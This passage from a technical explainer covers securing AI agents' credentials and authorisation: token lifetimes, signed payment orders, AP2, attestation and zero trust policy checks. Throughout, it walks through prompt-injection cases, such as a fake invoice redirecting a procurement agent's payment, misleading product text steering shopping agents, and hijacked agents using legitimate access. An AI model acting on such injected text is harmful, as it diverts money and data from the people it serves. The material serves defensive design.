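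IR 8587 only partly covers agents. NIST and CISA say that it applies when AI agents use signed tokens to reach systems and data, but they leave the wider risks of agent access to guidelines that they are still developing. Pogorelec (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*, reports that systems without such tokens are outside its main scope. That excludes ordinary static API keys, which are probably riskier to give an agent than signed tokens. NIST's blog post and the joint guidance make the case against static keys, but IR 8587 mostly describes what a company should do after replacing them.

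### Expiry and revocation

Expiry works even if nobody notices a theft. Revocation, which means cancelling a credential before it expires, can be much faster, but somebody has to discover the problem and the cancellation has to reach every service.

The second condition is difficult to meet with signed tokens. The payment system checks the signature without contacting the issuer, so it keeps accepting a token that the issuer has cancelled. Galluzzo and Regenscheid write that cutting off all of a user's access tokens may be "extremely complicated if not technically impossible". Their main solution is to make access tokens short-lived and have the issuer refuse to renew them, so that the thief loses access when the current token expires.

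A company that needs faster revocation has two other options. The payment system can check every token with the issuer, which makes revocation almost immediate but makes each request depend on the issuer. Or the issuer can publish a list of cancelled tokens for services to download, an approach the draft suggests that agencies consider. If services download the list every five minutes, a cancelled token may still work for up to five minutes, so the list helps modestly with tokens that last fifteen minutes and much more with tokens that last all day.

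Revoking a token may also leave other access in place. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes how an application may keep its own session open after the company disables the account, or keep trusting an old signing certificate it has stored. An attacker may also have used the stolen token to create a new credential. Wes cites a CISA exercise in which testers did this with a refresh token, and the new credential was still in place after the organisation responded.

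Wes recommends measuring the time from the revocation command until the last important system refuses access. The advice comes from a commercial newsletter that sells the fuller analysis, but it is sound and easy to test. After revoking the procurement agent's tokens, the company can send each system a harmless request with an old token and see which systems still accept it.

### What short lifetimes cost

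Short-lived tokens require someone to run an issuer that agents will call often. Suppose a company has 200 agents that each use five services around the clock. With fifteen-minute tokens, the agents would make 96,000 requests a day, or slightly more than one a second, which a single server can handle. But if every call needed its own token and each agent made ten calls a second, the issuer would have to handle 2,000 requests a second. Single-use tokens are therefore more practical for payments than for routine reading.

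Outages are a bigger concern. When the issuer goes down, an agent with a 90-day key keeps working, while agents with fifteen-minute tokens all stop within fifteen minutes. Agents that renew their tokens five minutes early can get through an outage of up to five minutes. The company could also let services accept expired tokens during an outage, but that would break the rule in IR 8587 and give attackers a reason to knock the issuer out.

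GitGuardian, a company that sells software for finding leaked secrets, also lists failed renewals and clock drift among the difficulties. If the payment system's clock is two minutes fast, it will reject a fifteen-minute token two minutes early. Nobody would notice the same error with a 90-day key. GitGuardian also warns about fallback keys, which are long-lived keys that a team keeps in case the normal system fails. A thief who finds one doesn't need the short-lived tokens.

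A token can expire before a long task is finished. An agent might place an order and then lose access before it records the order in the accounts. If it restarts the task, it may place the order twice. The software around the model needs to renew the token in time or keep track of which steps are complete. A token can also expire while the agent waits for approval. A manager may not approve Friday's payment until Monday, so it makes sense for the agent to request the payment token only after the approval.

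GitGuardian recommends setting a credential's lifetime according to the type of agent, its privileges and how it runs. It suggests granting permissions in stages for long jobs, and treating long-lived credentials as exceptions that need an owner and monitoring. The company profits from concern about leaked keys, but these are reasonable compromises. If short-lived tokens don't work for one old system, a team can keep a static key there without giving one to every agent.

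### A hijacked agent can get new tokens

Short credential lifetimes and DPoP are good defences if the attacker in the agencies' procurement scenario copied the agent's credentials. They don't help if the compromised tool fed instructions to the model. The agent's software would then authenticate with its genuine certificate and request a payment token, which the issuer would grant because making payments is part of the agent's role. The proof sent with each payment would also be valid.

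Just-in-time credentials do not change this unless the issuer uses something other than the agent's identity to decide whether to grant a token. The agencies describe a compromised agent as an insider threat, which can use its legitimate access while appearing to work normally. When its token expires, its software obtains another. At ten calls a second, the agent can make 36,000 calls an hour until somebody notices and removes it from the registry. Its last token may work for up to fifteen minutes after that.

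## Signing commands and attesting to an agent's code

A token can show that the procurement agent may make payments, but not which payment the agent requested. If a compromised gateway changes the account number on an order, the token remains valid. ASD's ACSC and its partners list four cryptographic measures that go beyond a valid token. They give each a single line and do not explain how they differ.

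| Measure | What it proves | Who checks it | Attack it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed commands | The holder of a known key approved exactly this command | The service that carries out the command | Altering or inventing a command |
| Integrity checks on task definitions | The agent's instructions and limits are the ones their owner approved | The agent's software and, ideally, the services it uses | Editing the stored instructions |
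| Fresh proof before every privileged call | The caller has the agent's private key now | The service that receives the call | Reusing a stolen token or an old proof |
| Attestation | The expected program is running, unmodified | A verifier, for the services that rely on it | Modifying or replacing the agent's program |

DPoP can supply the fresh proof, but it doesn't sign the payee or the amount. The company needs a signed command to protect those. If the command also includes the time and a unique number, it can supply the fresh proof too.

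The agencies do not specify who should sign. "Authorised commands and instructions" could mean the commands an agent sends or the instructions a person gives it, and signing one protects against different attacks from signing the other.

### A signed payment order

Suppose a supplier, Northfield Paper, has sent invoice 1207 for £4,800, and the agent's software writes this order:

| Field | Value |
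|---|---|
| Payee | Northfield Paper, account ending 3391 |
| Amount | £4,800 |
| Invoice | 1207 |
| Created | 10:00 |
| Expires | 10:05 |
| Unique number | A long random number |
| Key | The name of the procurement agent's key |

The joint guidance does not name a format for the signature. *HTTP Message Signatures* (RFC 9421), by Backman, Richer and Sporny, is a suitable standard for signing web requests. Visa already uses it to help merchants recognise approved shopping agents. The procurement agent's software could sign the order as follows.

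1. It puts the payee, amount and invoice number in the body of the request. It then calculates a hash of the body, which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. It lists the parts of the request that the signature will cover: the type of request, the payment system's address and the hash.
3. It adds the creation time, the expiry time, the unique number and the name of the key.
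4. It writes all this out in a fixed format, signs the resulting text with the agent's private key, and attaches the signature to the request.

The payment system then makes its own checks.

1. It looks up the key and confirms that it belongs to an agent that may sign payments.
2. It confirms that the signature covers everything the company requires.
3. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received and verifies the signature with the agent's public key.
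4. It hashes the body and compares the result with the signed hash.
5. It confirms that the order has not expired and that the unique number is new.

A payment system that does not compare the hashes is open to fraud. The signature covers only the hash, so an attacker could change the payee in the body and leave the old hash in place, and the signature would still be valid.

The standard lets each company decide which parts of a request an agent must sign, and a signature that covers too little makes the request look safer than it is. In an example from Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*, a shopping agent signs only the name of a website and the path of a page, and the signature lasts an hour. This is fine for browsing a catalogue, but on a payment order it would let a compromised gateway change the payee and the amount. Signing the type of request and the full address also prevents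 an attacker from sending a signed message somewhere its author did not intend. UCP's *Message Signatures*, a specification for online commerce, lists this attack.

Backman and colleagues also warn that a developer may turn off the signature check while debugging and forget to turn it back on. Nobody would notice, because genuine orders would still go through. The company should therefore send the payment system an order with an invalid signature from time to time and check that the system rejects it.

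### How the unique number stops a replay

An attacker who cannot alter the order may still send it again. The copy has a valid signature because nothing in it has changed, so without a further check Northfield could receive £4,800 ten times.

The payment system prevents this by storing the unique number when it accepts the order and refusing any later order with the same number. The attacker cannot substitute a new number, because the signature covers the original.

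The expiry time keeps the list of stored numbers short. The payment system will reject the order after 10:05 anyway, so it can then delete the number. If it receives two orders a second and each is valid for five minutes, it needs to store about 600 numbers at a time. If the payment system runs on several servers, they have to share the list, or the attacker could send the copy to a server that has not received the original.

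RFC 9421 makes both the unique number and the expiry time optional, so the company has to require them itself. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), a draft for automated visitors to websites, does require an expiry time, and Cloudflare says the unique number is compulsory for agents shopping with Visa and Mastercard.

The unique number identifies only the message, so if the connection drops and the agent signs a second order for invoice 1207, the new order will have a new number and pass every check. To avoid paying twice, the payment system also has to compare the invoice number with the payments it has already made.

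### A malicious invoice

Now suppose a fraudster sends the agent a copy of invoice 1207 with a new account number, ending 8820, and a note that Northfield has changed banks. The model reads the note and requests a payment to the new account. The agent's software writes the order, hashes it and signs it. The payment system runs all its checks, finds nothing wrong, and sends £4,800 to the fraudster.

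The signature protects the order only from the moment of signing, and by then the payee was already wrong.

*Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) demonstrates the same weakness in Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which requires signed records of each purchase an agent makes on a person's behalf. The researchers added misleading text to product descriptions, and shopping agents then put together purchases that passed every check in the protocol but did not match what the user had asked for. Some of the text induced the agent to look up another customer's payment methods before there was a purchase to sign.

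In one attack, a single factual claim, for example about stock, led the agent to choose a more expensive product. The text contained no command, and the attack succeeded 73.3% of the time on one Google model. This is worrying for invoices because developers can train a model to distrust commands from strangers, but a procurement agent is supposed to read and use facts such as a supplier's new bank details.

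*Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after cataloguing 48 threats to AP2 and demonstrating the most serious ones on a test system. Valid signatures did not ensure that a purchase reflected the user's intent if someone had manipulated what the agent read beforehand. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, so it requires implementers to treat every agent as a potential attacker and relies on signed limits to contain the damage.

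### The agent's signature and the person's

The agent's signature on an order shows that someone used the agent's key to approve it, but is not evidence that any person wanted the payment. Alice, the purchasing manager, could provide that evidence by signing with a key the agent cannot use.

AP2 allows for this in two ways, which Aviv and colleagues describe. If the user is present, she sees and approves the final purchase, and the signed records cover that exact purchase. If she will be away, she approves limits in advance, and the signed record of those limits includes the agent's public key. The agent later signs a particular purchase with its own key, and the merchant and the payment provider check that the purchase falls within her limits.

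The fake invoice would fare differently under each arrangement.

| Who signs | What they sign | Result of the fake invoice |
|---|---|---|
| The agent alone | The payment order | The fraudster receives the money |
| Alice | The final payment order | The fraud fails if Alice notices the new account |
| Alice in advance, then the agent | Up to £5,000 to Northfield's account ending 3391 | The payment system refuses the order |
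| Alice in advance, then the agent | Up to £50,000 to suppliers this month | The fraudster probably receives the money |

If Alice signs each order, she needs to see it on a screen that the agent does not control. Otherwise a hijacked agent could show her the old account number while she signs for the new one. Aviv and colleagues assume that the software displaying the purchase does not use a language model, and they make accurate display a separate security requirement. AP2 also permits a trusted provider to sign with its own key after the user approves, but the reliability of the evidence then depends on the provider.

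If Alice signs limits in advance, she does not have to look at every invoice, but someone has to write limits narrow enough to protect her. Louck and colleagues found that AP2's sample agent for purchases with the user present left the limits out. The accompanying software treats every purchase as within the limits when the list is empty, so the example many developers will start from lacks a protection that the protocol provides.

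The payment system also has to keep a running total, because an agent could otherwise send ten orders for £4,900, each below a £5,000 limit. In AP2, an agent may use the same signed limits for several purchases only if the limits allow it and the total stays within budget.

Louck and colleagues propose comparing each purchase with the merchant's listing as displayed. In their tests, this check and another on payment-method lookups stopped two of the three attacks without blocking any legitimate purchases. The remaining attack used a factual claim and left no mismatch to detect, so their system could only ask the user to confirm the extra spending.

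For invoices, the company can do better because it should already have a register of suppliers' bank accounts. If the payment system compares every order with the register, it will catch the account ending 8820. The procurement agent must not be able to edit the register, or the same fake invoice could get the agent to change both the order and the register.

### Protecting the task definition

Alice's limits are useless if an attacker can edit them. The task definition is usually a file containing the agent's standing instructions, the suppliers it may pay and the maximum amounts. Alice can sign this file, and the agent's software can be set not to load it if the signature does not match. If an insider then changed a limit from £5,000 to £500,000, the agent would stop working instead of making larger payments.

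An attacker who controls the agent's software could skip this check, so it is safer for the payment system to keep its own copy of the signed limits and compare orders with them. The agent must not have access to Alice's key, because it could then approve new instructions for itself.

The file should also have a version number or an expiry date. Otherwise, an attacker could replace the current file with last year's, which has a genuine signature and perhaps a higher limit.

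These measures do not make the model follow the file. The fake invoice causes the model to act against the task definition without changing it. The agencies also advise operators to compare an agent's active objectives with an approved baseline before it acts. That might help here, but they do not explain how to determine a model's active objectives.

### Why mutual TLS is weak evidence

The agencies overstate what mutual TLS can do when they write that it ensures non-repudiation, meaning evidence so strong that whoever took an action cannot plausibly deny it.

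*The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (Rescorla, 2026) sets out the current standard. Each side signs only the handshake, not the messages that follow. The two sides protect those messages with secret keys, derived from the handshake, that both of them know.

Suppose the company denies ordering the payment to account 8820, and an outside payment provider produces a recording of the connection as proof. The company can answer that the provider wrote the order itself, because the provider had all the keys it needed to do so and a judge could not tell a real message from a fabricated one. For this reason, *TLS-N* (Ritzdorf, Wüst and colleagues, 2018) concludes that someone who sends a message over TLS can later deny having sent it. TLSNotary, a project for proving where web data came from, also warns that TLS does not provide non-repudiation.

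The agencies may have meant something weaker. While the connection is open, the payment system can check that the order came from the agent and log which certificate the agent used. That log is useful in an internal investigation if the investigators trust the payment system and its administrators, but it will not convince an outsider who trusts neither side.

For evidence, the company needs a separate signature on each order, and the agent should sign with a private key that nobody else has. RFC 9421 also permits a shared-key method called HMAC, but anyone who can check an HMAC signature can also forge one.

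The company may also want proof that the provider received the order. A signed reply of "accepted" is not much use unless it shows which order it answers. Under RFC 9421, the provider can show this by signing its reply together with the hash of the original order. AP2 also has signed receipts, and its *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes how to use the signed records as evidence in a dispute.

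If the agent's certificate lasts only a few hours, the company has to store a copy of it with each signed order, or an investigator next year may be unable to establish whose key signed the order. Even with that copy, the investigator cannot tell from the signature whether a thief had the key. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a submission to NIST from an identity vendor, recommends tying each action to the agent's credentials and to a chain of authority that leads back to a responsible person or organisation.

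### Choosing an algorithm that will last

RFC 9421 describes three families of public-key signature: RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519. A large enough quantum computer could forge all of them. NIST has standardised a replacement, ML-DSA, and RFC 9421 allows companies to use other algorithms if the signer and verifier agree. The main drawback is that ML-DSA signatures are much larger, at least 2,420 bytes compared with 64 for Ed25519.

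No existing quantum computer is known to be powerful enough to forge the older signatures, but governments already urge organisations to move to post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers. A company building a signing system now should make the algorithm easy to replace. It should use post-quantum signatures first for orders that may have to serve as evidence for many years, because someone who later breaks the old algorithm could forge an order and backdate it.

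### Attestation, step by step

A signature shows which key was used to sign a command but not what software was using the key. Attestation is meant to identify that software. SPIRE does a simple form of attestation by querying the operating system for the container image an agent started from, but an attacker who controls the operating system can falsify the result.

Stronger forms of attestation use a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), which applies the technique to services that relay requests to models, explains that even the operating system cannot read or change the code running there. Attestation could work as follows for the procurement agent.

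1. The company builds the agent's program and records its hash.
2. The agent starts inside a TEE. The processor hashes the code as it loads, and the result is called the measurement.
3. The agent creates a new pair of keys inside the TEE. The private key never leaves.
4. A verifier sends a fresh random number. The processor signs a statement that contains the measurement, the agent's public key and the random number.
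5. The verifier checks that a genuine processor signed the statement, that the random number is the right one, and that the measurement matches the recorded hash.
6. If so, the verifier issues a short-lived credential tied to the agent's key. The payment system accepts orders only from an agent with this credential.

The random number prevents an attacker from modifying the program and then presenting a statement made before the change. Including the public key prevents the attacker from using a genuine agent's statement for a different program. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* describes a similar use, in which a bank's system interacts with another system only if that system is known to be in a good state.

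*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, recommends attestation for agents whose tasks need higher assurance. The group is concerned that attackers could replace an approved model while the agent keeps its credentials. It wants companies to compare the model with a signed manifest when the agent runs, and to block high-impact actions immediately if the check fails.

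This works best when the company runs the model itself. Many agents send their requests to a model on a provider's servers, so the company's TEE contains only the software around the model, and the provider could update the model without changing the measurement. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a partial remedy called a web proof, in which a notary takes part in the connection and signs a record of it. The record can prove which server sent an answer, but not which model produced it.

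Secret code is another obstacle to attestation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) says that a verifier has to know what code it is attesting to. If a vendor will not reveal its agent's code, a customer can confirm that the program has not changed but not that it is safe. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* says that attestation proves "code identity, not benignity". A measurement is good evidence of safety only if someone has audited the source code and others can rebuild exactly the same program from it.

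### Unchanged code can still pay the wrong account

Someone who knows the code of an ordinary payroll program and the payroll data can work out what the program will do. A language model's next action is much harder to predict, and it depends heavily on the text in its context. The fake invoice changes only that text, so the program and the model are unchanged and the measurement stays the same.

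Attestation therefore helps against an attacker who modifies the agent, for example by adding code that copies its payment tokens, but not against one who only sends the agent a malicious invoice.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026), which concerns agents on supercomputers, proposes "behavioral attestation" to deal with hijacked agents that still have valid credentials and permissions. Software would continuously verify that an agent's actions stay within an authorised boundary. Despite the name, this is closer to authorisation and monitoring than to checking code, and it depends on how tight the boundary is. A rule that allows payments to suppliers of up to £5,000 would probably allow the fraudulent payment. The paper notes that analysing behaviour is difficult because a hijacked agent's actions remain broadly consistent with its role.

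Attestation is more informative about ordinary software than about a model. The company could move the signing key from the agent to a small separate program that signs a payment only if the account matches the supplier register. This program contains no model and always makes the same decision for the same order and register. If the payment system can confirm that nobody has modified the program, the company can be sure that it will not sign an order for account 8820 unless someone has changed the register.

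## Checking authorisation before each action

Many systems check a program's permissions once, when it starts, and reuse the result for as long as it runs. This is fast and works reasonably well for a payroll program that does the same thing every month. But an AI agent might read a stranger's email hours after the check and act on it, and the check would not have taken that email into account. ASD's ACSC and its partners therefore want a central policy decision point to verify identity and authorisation for every request.

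### How an old "allow" helps an attacker

In the agencies' customer support scenario, an agent sorts tickets and looks up account information with the help of another company's scheduling component. Suppose that when the agent starts at 9:00, its software checks whether the agent may use the account-management functions and stores the answer, "allow". At 11:00 an attacker takes over the scheduling component and gets the agent to change the email address on a customer's account. The software finds the stored answer and makes the change.

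Checking again at 11:00 would not necessarily have stopped this. If the rule is that the support agent may manage accounts, every check will give the same answer. A new check helps if the facts have changed. If the security team noticed the break-in at 11:20 and withdrew the agent's access, a new check would block the attacker's next action, but a stored answer would let the attacker carry on until somebody restarted the agent. A new check also helps if the rule covers the details of the request. For example, the organisation could allow a change of email address only when that customer has an open ticket asking for one.

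Poor separation then lets the attacker reach the billing and refund agents. The refund system needs its own check and should not treat a request as approved just because it comes from a neighbouring agent.

### One payment, step by step

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) sets out the NIST design that the agencies recommend. A policy enforcement point sits in front of a service and can block requests to it. A policy decision point consists of a policy engine, which decides whether to allow each request, and a policy administrator, which has the decision carried out. The procurement agent's £4,800 payment to Northfield Paper could go through these components as follows.

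1. The agent's software sends the payment order. The enforcement point, a gateway in front of the payment system, intercepts it.
2. The gateway verifies the agent's credential and signature. It then sends the decision point a description of the request: the identity (the procurement agent), the action (pay £4,800), the resource (Northfield's account ending 3391) and the context (the time and the invoice number).
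3. The policy engine gathers any other facts it needs, such as whether Northfield is an approved supplier and whether the agent's machine has known vulnerabilities.
4. It applies the company's rules, reaches a decision and logs it.
5. The policy administrator passes the decision to the gateway, which forwards the order or blocks it.

The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that the log also include the reason for the decision and the policy version. Without the version, an investigator could not tell whether the payment followed the rules that applied at the time.

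Rose and colleagues compare the enforcement point to airport security, where passengers go through once and everyone in the departure area then counts as trusted. The trusted area should be as small as possible, so the enforcement point belongs close to the service it protects. For an agent, the enforcement point should also be outside the agent's own software, which an attacker may control. There must also be no way to bypass the enforcement point. If the procurement agent has a password for the payment database, it can pay suppliers without going through the gateway.

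The joint guidance is stricter than the NIST design about how often to check authorisation. Rose and colleagues define zero trust in terms of decisions on each request, but one of their principles allows access for a whole session and accepts a check made "sometime recently". That may be fine for an employee reading documents, but an agent can take hundreds of actions in one session, and any of them may result from something it has just read.

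NIST and 24 collaborators have built 19 zero trust systems from commercial products, so the design is well established for ordinary IT. It is less clear what the rules for an agent should be. According to WorkOS's summary of NIST's project, NIST is asking how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions aren't fully predictable.

### Four ways to write a permission

A company can start by dividing up the agent's access. In the coalition's worked example, an invoice agent is allowed to read invoices in one system, read purchase orders in a second, and make payments within strict limits in a third. The limits are the difficult part because some ways of writing permissions cannot express them.

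| Form | The procurement agent's permission | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Role | May use the payment system | Limits on the action, amount and payee |
| OAuth scope | May make payments | Limits on the amount and payee |
| Attribute-based rule | May pay approved suppliers up to £5,000 | The particular invoice |
| Rich Authorization Request | May pay £4,800 to Northfield's account ending 3391 for invoice 1207 | A way to decide whether to grant it |

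Roles are easy to manage, but they tend to become too broad. NIST says broad role-based permissions remain a problem and that moving to modern protocols doesn't automatically solve it. Rose and colleagues advise against giving a user or program a right just because it fits a role. The joint guidance does recommend roles, each with the minimum permissions, and a company can add finer rules.

OAuth scopes can separate reading from paying, but they are too coarse to specify a particular payment. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, gives the example "please let me transfer an amount of 45 Euros to Merchant A".

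An attribute-based rule can use any fact about the agent, the request or the circumstances. This one for the procurement agent is adapted from the coalition's example:

```
Allow the procurement agent to make a payment when:
    the person it acts for is an accounts payable analyst
    AND the amount is no more than £5,000
    AND the supplier is on the approved list
    AND the account number matches the supplier register
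    AND the risk score is below 70
```

The coalition's version does not have the line about the account number, which is the only one likely to stop the fake invoice.

### Permission for one exact payment

With a Rich Authorization Request, the agent asks the token issuer for permission to make a particular payment. A shortened request for the genuine invoice might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
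  "actions": ["initiate"],
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "GBP", "amount": "4800.00" },
  "creditorName": "Northfield Paper",
  "creditorAccount": "ending 3391",
  "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 1207"
}
```

The last field gives the purpose of the payment. If the issuer agrees, it ties these details to the token, and the payment system refuses any order that does not match them. Someone who stole the token could use it only to pay Northfield's invoice.

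But the agent fills in the details. If it has accepted the fake invoice as real, the request will name the fraudster's account, and a token for that request would not prevent the fraud. Lodderstedt and colleagues mainly describe a case in which the issuer shows the details to a user and asks for consent. When an agent acts in its own right, the issuer checks the request against its policy for that agent, which could be the attribute-based rule above. The company can therefore use the rule to decide whether to grant a token, and the detailed request to limit that token to one payment.

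Detailed requests take more work than scopes because each service defines its own fields, and there is no standard way to tell whether one request covers more access than another. Developers can also grant too much by accident, because an entry that lists several actions and several kinds of data permits every combination. For example, a developer may want an agent to read invoices and make payments. If one entry lists "read" and "write" with "invoices" and "payments", the agent can also alter invoices. The developer needs a separate entry for each task.

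The IETF Internet-Draft *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (2026) would make the fields easier to discover. A service could reject an inadequate request and send back the details the agent needs to ask for. The issuer would still have to decide whether to grant that permission.

New rules will also block some legitimate work. Rose and colleagues expect an initial "tuning" phase in which administrators correct wrong refusals. According to slides from MCP Dev Summit (2026), developers should write tests for a policy before connecting it to anything, and extend it to more tools only after it has worked with real traffic.

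### What AuthZEN standardises

A company may buy its payment gateway from one vendor and its decision point from another. *Authorization API 1.0* (Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale, 2026) defines a common format for the messages between the two. The standard is usually called AuthZEN, after the OpenID Foundation working group that produced it.

The enforcement point sends the decision point a subject, an action and a resource, with context if needed. The decision point answers true or false, and it can add a reason or require the subject to authenticate more strongly. The AuthZEN standard does not cover how to write the rules or how the decision point keeps track of earlier requests, so a company could follow the standard and still approve every payment.

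OpenID Foundation members approved the Authorization API 1.0 specification by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions, according to the foundation's *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved* (2026). Logius, the Dutch government's digital service, has published its own version, the *NLgov Profile for OpenID AuthZEN Authorization API 1.0.0*.

*AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization* (Tulshibagwale and Olivier, 2026) extends AuthZEN to the tools that agents reach through MCP. Each tool comes with a mapping from its inputs to the subject, action, resource and context. A gateway can then check the values in each call before the tool runs, for example to let an agent open one customer's record but not another's. The OpenID Foundation (2026) adopted the profile as a working group draft in June, along with a draft for actions that need an approval or some other step first.

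The tool's author writes the mapping. This is convenient, but if a payment tool's mapping leaves out the account number, the decision point can't check that number. A company should therefore review the mapping before it uses somebody else's tool.

### Allow lists of tools

The agencies recommend restricting agents to an approved list of tools and versions, and regularly verifying that these are secure. This blocks any unapproved tool, including one whose persuasive description would otherwise lead the model to select it.

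The agencies warn that an incomplete or outdated list may give agents more access than intended. Suppose the company approves a calendar tool that can only read appointments, and the next version can also send email. If the list names the tool but not the version, the agent can send email without anyone's approval. The list should also identify the exact program, for example by its hash, because an attacker can publish a malicious tool under a familiar name.

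A general-purpose tool can make the rest of the list pointless. If the procurement agent is allowed to run any command on its machine, it can probably do what many of the excluded tools do. The company should either remove such a tool or check each command separately.

### Agents must not change their own privileges

If the procurement agent could edit its own rules, an attacker would only have to get it to raise the £5,000 limit. The agencies' ban is meant to prevent this. The agencies also want operators to log and audit changes to any agent's privileges.

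A company needs to apply this ban to the approved list and the supplier register, which the attribute-based rule above relies on, as well as to the file that contains the rules. The agent could also gain rights by adding itself to another role, or by approving a change to the code that produces the risk score. An administrator should list every fact that a rule uses and check who can alter it.

Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent that manages access into granting the attacker more access. If the company's procurement agent can't edit permissions but can send requests to an IT agent that does, the company could still be vulnerable.

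### Trust scores

The agencies recommend trust scores but do not explain how to calculate them or what should happen when a score is low. They also cite no evidence that the scores work.

Rose and colleagues describe a more detailed design, in which the policy engine can combine several sources of information, each with its own weight, into a confidence level. If the level is below the threshold for a resource, the engine denies the request or grants less access, such as permission to read a file but not change it. The engine may also consider recent history. For example, a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day might trigger an alert by opening more than 100. Rose and colleagues offer these as illustrations and do not measure how many attackers such a system catches. The coalition also gives no method for calculating the score behind its threshold of 70.

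False alarms could be a serious problem. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 requests a day, 10 of them malicious, and a detector flags 90% of the malicious requests and 1% of the others. The detector would flag 9 malicious requests and about 100 harmless ones, so roughly eleven out of twelve warnings would be false. If each warning lowered the score, the agent would soon lose permissions it needs. An outsider could also send the agent strange emails to lower its score and stop it from paying anyone.

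The fake invoice might not affect the score, because a £4,800 payment to Northfield is normal for this agent. Even when an attack looks unusual, the score may not fall until the first payment has gone through.

A score is still useful for limiting an attack that lasts for hours, such as one that copies thousands of invoices. It is safest as one condition among several, as in the coalition's rule. If the engine used only a weighted total, a genuine certificate and a healthy machine might outweigh a wrong account number.

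### Five payments of £4,000

Suppose a fraudster at an approved supplier sends a false invoice for £20,000 and asks the agent to pay it in five instalments of £4,000. Each payment is below the £5,000 cap and goes to the registered account, so the decision point allows all five.

Checking every request does not solve this if the decision point evaluates each one alone. Gazitt and colleagues note that many authorisation systems keep no record of earlier requests and rely on the enforcement point to supply all the relevant facts. AuthZEN lets an enforcement point send several requests in one message, but the decision point evaluates them independently, so it could approve each of the five payments without adding them up, even if they arrived together.

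The company needs limits on totals as well.

| Limits in force | Result of five payments on one day | Most the supplier can receive in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| £5,000 per payment | All five pass | No maximum |
| The above, and £10,000 per supplier per day | Two pass | £300,000 |
| The above, and £15,000 per supplier in any 30 days | Two pass | £15,000 |

The payment system should check the total and reserve the money in a single step, then release the money if the payment fails. If five orders arrive at the same moment and the system checks all of them before recording any, the total will be zero at each check and all five will pass.

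The total should also cover every agent that can pay the supplier. Otherwise, two agents with a daily limit of £10,000 each could together pay £20,000. A genuine invoice for £20,000 would exceed the limits, so a person would have to approve it.

### When the decision point is slow or unavailable

*What the NSA Agentic AI Advisory Actually Requires*, an article from Permit.io, calls continuous checking the hardest control in the joint guidance. It argues that very few organisations can evaluate detailed rules at every tool call without slowing the work too much. The difficulty is real, although Permit.io sells software for such checks.

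The delay may be tolerable. If each check takes 20 milliseconds, a job with 100 tool calls takes two seconds longer, and the model probably needs more time than that to produce a single request. An outage is worse because it affects every agent that depends on the decision point. A decision point that works 99.9% of the time is down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Rose and colleagues warn that an operational error could stop an entire enterprise from functioning.

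During an outage, the gateway can fail closed, refusing every request, or fail open, letting every request through. The coalition requires gateways to fail closed for highly capable agents, with a plan for halting the agents or returning the work to people. This is clearly right for payments, since an attacker could otherwise remove the check by knocking out the decision point.

Running several copies of the decision point reduces the risk. NIST's *Architecture and Builds* allows the policy engine to be a federation of systems instead of a single one. All the copies need the same rules, and the same running totals to catch the split payments. The gateway could also store decisions for a short time, but that brings back a smaller version of the problem in the customer support scenario. Storing an "allow" for 30 seconds may be acceptable for reading a product catalogue, but the company should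 check every payment afresh.

A central decision point is also a valuable target, because an attacker who controls it can approve any request. A careless administrator can do similar damage by mistake. Rose and colleagues want organisations to log every change to the decision point's configuration and make it subject to audit.

### Permitted actions can still do harm

One reader of NIST's post objected that "permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." If the procurement agent is allowed to order paper from any of three approved suppliers, a misleading product description could lead it to choose the most expensive one every time without breaking any rules.

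Harm can also come from a combination of permitted actions. The coalition describes a support agent that collects sensitive records from its customer database and knowledge base, then emails them outside the company. It suggests marking an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data, and blocking its access to outside services until someone clears the mark. This could work well for an agent that rarely needs both sensitive data and outside services. The procurement agent reads confidential contracts and writes to suppliers all day, so the company would have to clear the mark constantly or find a narrower rule, such as letting the agent email each supplier only about that supplier's own contract.

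The agencies also suggest having a second agent validate new tasks against policy before the first one carries them out. The second agent might flag a purchase that makes no sense, which is hard to do with a fixed rule. But the same text could mislead both agents, so the second agent should not replace the limits on amounts and payees.

The decision point also needs the identity of the user the agent is acting for. Olivier warns that an agent acting for a user with implicitly delegated access is "exactly the setup that produces confused-deputy failures". If the calendar bot's request identifies only the bot, the decision point will let it open the directors' calendars. It can block that access only if the request also identifies the employee who asked.

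## Passing authority from a person to an agent and on to other agents

The calendar bot has two ways to identify the employee it is helping. If it impersonates her, its token names only her, and the calendar system treats the request as her own. If she delegates authority to it, the token names both of them, which shows that the bot is acting for her. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, sets out this distinction.

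In both cases the system can block access to the directors' calendars, because it can identify who made the request. Delegation also lets the system apply a separate rule to the bot, so the company could let the employee open her own medical appointments but block the bot from opening them.

Impersonation can be less dangerous than lending someone a password. Jones and colleagues note that an issuer can limit an impersonation token by scope or time, or to a single use. But the log will still contain only the employee's name, even if the bot made the mistake. NIST also regards running an agent under a developer's local account as impersonation.

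### What the joint guidance asks for

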